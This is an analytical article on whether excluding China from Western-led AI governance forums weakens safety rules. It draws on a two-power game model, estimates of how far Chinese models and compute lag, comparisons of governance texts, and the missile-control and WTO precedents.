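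For China, expansion is the weakest part of the case. The Global Partnership grew from 15 members to 47 and Pax Silica from seven to about 25, so coalitions can expand. But Downs and his co-authors' argument depends on outsiders' preferences moving towards those of the founders, and on the founders then admitting them. China may never want what the founders want, and even if it did, a single member could block its admission under the Global Partnership's consensus rule.

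### The case against

Critics of exclusion argue that a safety rule protects people everywhere only if it covers everyone who can build a dangerous model, and some of the most capable developers are Chinese. Chatham House made this point about Britain's proposed Manchester Compact. Defenders of coalitions can answer that partial rules still protect people who use the models they cover, and that China regulates its own developers. Whether that is enough depends on how close Chinese developers are to the frontier and on what the rule is meant to do.

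They also fear rival standards. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to write AI rules would win little support without models that people abroad want to use. It cites a report that users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. Engineers abroad who build on those models may also adopt Chinese testing tools and reporting formats. A company can comply with two sets of formats, but merging the two becomes more expensive as more businesses build around each.

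The remaining objection concerns legitimacy. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends including more governments, companies and civil society groups from poorer countries in the bodies that write technical standards, so that the standards are more legitimate and suit different needs. This argument applies at least as much to the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives the UN sampled as it does to China. The same paper opposes consolidating AI governance in one place, so it evidently treats wider participation as possible without a single global body.

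Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp found in 2020 that fragmentation has drawbacks but lets competing forums experiment and adapt, according to a summary by Guey and colleagues. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman and colleagues separate questions about how AI governance works from questions about whether it is just. Admitting China might make a group more representative without making its rules stronger, so a person can support admission as fair and still doubt that it would produce a shared regime.

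### An illustration with two powers

A simple game with invented payoffs shows when a seat in a forum would change a country's behaviour. Two powers, A and B, each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two sides do better if both restrain (3 each) than if both race (1 each). But each gains by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other restrains and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Without some way to change the payoffs, both race, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

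Now suppose that others detect a racer with probability *p*, and that detection lowers the racer's payoff by 4, perhaps through lost trade or lost access to chips. If the rival shows restraint, racing is worth 4 − 4*p* on average and restraint is worth 3, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds 0.25. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 − 4*p* and restraint is worth 0, which gives the same threshold. Without detection, racing is always worth 1 more than restraint, so restraint is better when the probability of detection multiplied by the resulting loss is greater than 1.

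| Position of the country | Chance of detection | Cost if detected | Value of racing against a restrained rival | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the group | 0.2 | 4 | 3.2 | Race |
| Inside, but nothing else changes | 0.2 | 4 | 3.2 | Race |
| Inside, with inspections | 0.3 | 4 | 2.8 | Restrain |
| Inside, with benefits it could lose | 0.2 | 6 | 2.8 | Restrain |

In this game, including China helps only if membership raises the chance that violations are detected or the penalty for them. Most of the forums that excluded China could have done little to raise either. The Global Partnership, for example, conducts no inspections and imposes no penalties, so Chinese membership would have left both roughly unchanged.

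Suppose the rule against racing in this game binds only one side, because the coalition can detect and punish only its own member. If the outsider races, the member gets 0 for obeying and would get 1 if it left the coalition and raced too. It therefore has a reason to leave, unless the outsider is too far behind for its racing to matter.

Real governments differ from these players. A government that expects to win the race outright may prefer racing to mutual restraint, and punishing a great power also hurts whoever does it. Evidence can also change the payoffs. If leaders came to believe that even a lone racer would probably lose control of its system, they would value racing at less than 3 and hold back even without monitoring. Shared scientific work could persuade them of that, but Chinese experts already contribute to the International AI Safety Report and the UN's panel, so China doesn't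 need to join a coalition to see the evidence.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier that it matters if a rule doesn't cover them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, were behind closed models on 3 December. For each open-weight model, he found the first day when a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of AI benchmarks.

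The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The gap then grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model appeared. Several earlier flagship releases, from China and the United States, had been roughly two to six months behind at launch. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

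These figures could be wrong in either direction. Raschka compares public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so American companies could be more than 93 days ahead. Chinese developers may also have closed models better than the ones they give away. A benchmark score is also only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

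A lag of two to four months has different consequences for different rules:

- A rule that makes companies test their products or disclose faults still protects the customers of those companies, even if Chinese firms ignore it.
- A rule that keeps a dangerous capability off the market may buy only a few months if it binds American companies alone. Those months could still be valuable for repairing software or preparing hospitals, but someone could then download a Chinese model with a similar ability.
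- A long pause in development would be the hardest rule to sustain on one side, since Chinese developers could pass the American ones before it ended. They might take longer than the lag suggests if they learn partly from American work, which would also slow down.

Admitting China to a forum would not by itself solve the second problem, because the forum's members would also have to agree on when a developer may release a model's weights. At Bletchley, the Chinese vice minister defended open release, and American companies publish weights too. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure.

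Beijing may impose limits for its own reasons. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download the companies' models. Such a restriction would close part of the gap in coverage without an international agreement, though it would make Chinese models less attractive abroad.

### The gap in computing power

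China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with figures on Huawei's chip sales. The working buildings probably hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.

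Together these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. The researchers' 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. They looked at several other Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed this one. They expect this site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

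Figures that cover more than a single site also show a large gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire usable domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

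China is far behind in chips but only a few months behind in models. One likely reason is that a developer needs only one sufficiently large cluster to train a good model, while much of the rest of a country's computing power goes on experiments and serving users. Chinese developers can also use efficient methods and chips in foreign data centres, although the US government restricted their use of those chips in November.

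China's absence does less damage to a rule that covers only the largest training runs, because China has less computing power and few sites there could carry out such a run. Without China, a rule based on what a model can do would miss much more, because Chinese developers reach similar capabilities a little later with fewer chips. Governments that exclude China therefore have a reason to prefer rules based on computing power, though those rules will work less well as training becomes more efficient.

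Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of a Chinese data centre without entering it or asking permission, so a rule on data centre size could be partly checkable even if China stayed outside the group that wrote it. But satellite images can't show what the chips are training, and a range of 36,000 to 141,000 is too wide to prove a small violation. Inspectors could do better, but they would need China's consent.

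### What Chinese and Western texts have in common

A seat would be of little use to China if the two sides wanted entirely different things. Researchers have examined whether they do by comparing governance texts. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in American and Chinese documents. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied which words appear near one another in official texts. Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, compared four international organisations. Guey and colleagues scored AI institutions by their membership and priorities.

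| Study | Sample | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024 | Read in the original languages, coded 430 passages by hand, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak |
| Guo and Zhang | Official texts from the EU, the United States and China, 2023 to 2025 | Measured by computer how closely terms were linked |
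| Guey and colleagues | 15 international AI instruments and institutions | Scored each for openness of membership and emphasis on seven principles |
| Turobov and colleagues | 714 documents from the UN, NATO, the WTO and the OECD, 2016 to March 2024 | Used ChatGPT to help identify themes, with manual review |

Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate overlap between the two countries' documents on every major risk they tracked except privacy. The documents were very similar on making AI systems reliable and telling users how those systems work. They overlapped less on what to do about the risks, with moderate overlap on outside audits, licensing and model evaluations, and weak overlap on liability and the disclosure of information.

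The two sides sometimes classified the same danger differently. American documents judged the risk of chemical weapons by how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. A Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. These approaches could produce different verdicts on the same system, because a model could pass a test for forbidden content and still give an expert useful help in small, innocent-looking pieces.

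This study is useful because it left out international declarations, where governments may choose words to please one another. But 161 of its 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The study also lacks a measure of how consistently different readers coded the same passages. The Chinese side has changed as well. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's later risk evaluations had come closer to American and British ones.

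Guo and Zhang are more pessimistic. They found that "safety" was most closely linked to "health" in EU texts and to "robustness" in American texts, while its Chinese equivalent, *anquan*, was most closely linked to "stability". They argue that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. In their view, shared words hide these differences, and rivalry alone can't explain why the rules diverge.

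Judging by their published counts, some of these links seem to rest on very little text. They moved a 15-word window through the documents and counted how often two terms appeared in it together. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". If the window moved one word at a time, a single use of "robustness" would produce all 15, so the American result may depend on one sentence. The European result is much better supported, with 715 shared windows. The comparison with Chinese is also uneven, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

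A bigger problem with their conclusion is that, by their own measures, the EU and the United States differ from each other as well as from China, yet both belong to the Global Partnership and the testing network. Different legal traditions evidently don't prevent governments from running the same test, though they may still prevent a single law, which few people expect.

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave each institution an "orientation" score. They added its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. The Global Partnership scored −1, the Council of Europe's treaty −1.5 and China's planned organisation +2. They concluded that AI governance is acquiring a second pole. The formula exaggerates the division a little because it treats safety and development as opposites, so an institution that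 strongly emphasised both would score close to zero. The Bletchley Declaration, which China backed, scored −1, the same as the Global Partnership, so China has accepted at least one text on the rights and safety side of the scale.

Turobov and colleagues found that the approaches of the four organisations they studied complemented one another, and they recommend cooperation on practical subjects such as farming, health care and cybersecurity. This is weak evidence about China, since about 70% of the documents came from the OECD and NATO, and China belongs to neither.

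The studies suggest that a common list of risks is realistic and that a common way of testing for them is possible but unfinished. They offer little evidence about whether either government would accept enforcement, because the domestic goals in a policy document don't show what a government would let a rival inspect.

### Missiles and trade as precedents

China has faced the choice between joining a Western group and staying outside it before. It stayed outside the missile control regime and joined the WTO, and these cases show what each choice can achieve.

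The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit exports of missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. It is a set of voluntary guidelines, not a treaty, and its members admit new ones by consensus. China had no part in writing the guidelines. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991 over missile technology for Pakistan, and lifted them the next year after China promised to follow the guidelines. The United States imposed further sanctions in 1993, and China made a more specific promise in 1994. In 2002 China published its own export rules, with a control list close to the regime's.

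China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. The members did not agree to admit it, mainly because the United States and others thought Chinese companies were still supplying missile programmes abroad. Despite its exclusion, China adopted many of the regime's rules, though partially and under pressure. It had committed itself to the original 1987 guidelines but did not accept later revisions in the same way. Similarly, it endorsed the OECD's AI principles through the G20 but not the 2024 changes to them.

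The WTO is an example of a coalition that expanded. It grew out of a 1947 trade agreement among 23 countries. China applied to rejoin that agreement in 1986 and became a WTO member in December 2001, after fifteen years of negotiation. It cut tariffs, rewrote many laws and accepted a court-like system for settling disputes. In 2014, WTO judges ruled against China's limits on rare earth exports, and China removed the limits the following year.

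Joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) did not settle the larger disagreement about China's economic system. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on terms that failed to produce an open, market-oriented economy. The United States also blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. Defenders of China's accession reply that it changed many specific practices, and that other members would have had less influence over China had it stayed out.

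| | Missile controls | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| China's position | Outside, after an unsuccessful application | Member since 2001 |
| Why China accepted rules | To end American sanctions and gain technology | To secure access to foreign markets |
| Who detected violations | Mostly American intelligence agencies | Other members, through reviews and complaints |
| Cost of a violation | American sanctions | Adverse rulings and permitted retaliation |
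| Result | Partial adoption, with disputes over compliance | Wide legal changes, with lasting disputes over state support |

Both cases fit the game fairly well. China changed its behaviour when others could detect violations and penalize them, whether or not it had a seat. WTO membership broadened China's commitments and gave it the right to bring its own complaints, which probably made the commitments easier to accept.

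No AI forum yet offers China an incentive comparable to the market access that comes with WTO membership. The Global Partnership offers meetings and influence over guidance. Access to advanced chips might be a large enough incentive, but the United States restricts it because it sees China as a rival. AI is also harder to monitor than tariffs or missile sales, since a model is a file that anyone with access to it can copy.

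### Exclusion or rivalry?

The WTO case shows that governments can belong to the same institution and still be rivals. Rivalry could therefore explain both China's exclusion and the disagreement over shared rules, even if neither caused the other. In that case, the United States keeps China out of its groups because it distrusts China, and distrust on both sides also prevents the two countries from accepting mutual limits.

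The best way to separate the effect of exclusion from that of rivalry would be to compare similar forums that admitted and excluded China while the rivalry stayed constant. Nobody can run that experiment, but China's access to forums has varied since 2023, which provides some evidence. China signed broad texts at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi. It also had a seat at the ministers' meeting in Seoul and at the later summits on military AI, but declined to sign the more detailed texts there. This suggests that a seat was enough for China to accept general principles but not specific commitments. The comparison is imperfect because China's reasons for refusing are unclear.

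Admitting China to every existing group would not remove American objections to global AI governance. The United States had full access to these forums, yet it refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit and voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Rivalry doesn't rule out agreement. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in 2026 despite the chip controls and without belonging to the same coalition. They seem able to cooperate when both fear the same accident and neither has to reveal much.

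Exclusion probably does some harm of its own, mainly through technical standards. The testing network has spent two years developing methods without Chinese institutes, which have developed theirs separately. Companies and regulators will build on both, so a common method will become harder to adopt each year. This could happen even if relations between Washington and Beijing improved.

Exclusion may also weaken officials in Beijing who favour cooperation, by making Western safety rules look like an attempt to hold China back. This is plausible and consistent with Chinese complaints about "exclusive groupings", but there is little public evidence about arguments inside the Chinese government. More clearly, China's own forums give it an alternative when it dislikes a proposal, which improves its bargaining position and makes it less likely to accept rules written by others.

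The effect of leaving China out probably depends on the kind of regime. Exclusion is an obstacle to common tests, definitions and incident reports, and governments could remove part of that obstacle while the rivalry with China continues. Rivalry is a much larger obstacle than exclusion to binding limits on frontier models. Including China would help with those limits mainly if membership came with inspections or with valuable benefits that China would lose by breaking the rules.

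Governments could test this judgement without much effort. The network could invite Chinese institutes to work on translation and grading while the chip controls stayed in place. If the two sides' methods then converged, exclusion would look like the main cause of the earlier divergence. If they met regularly and still built incompatible tests, rivalry or domestic politics would be the better explanation.
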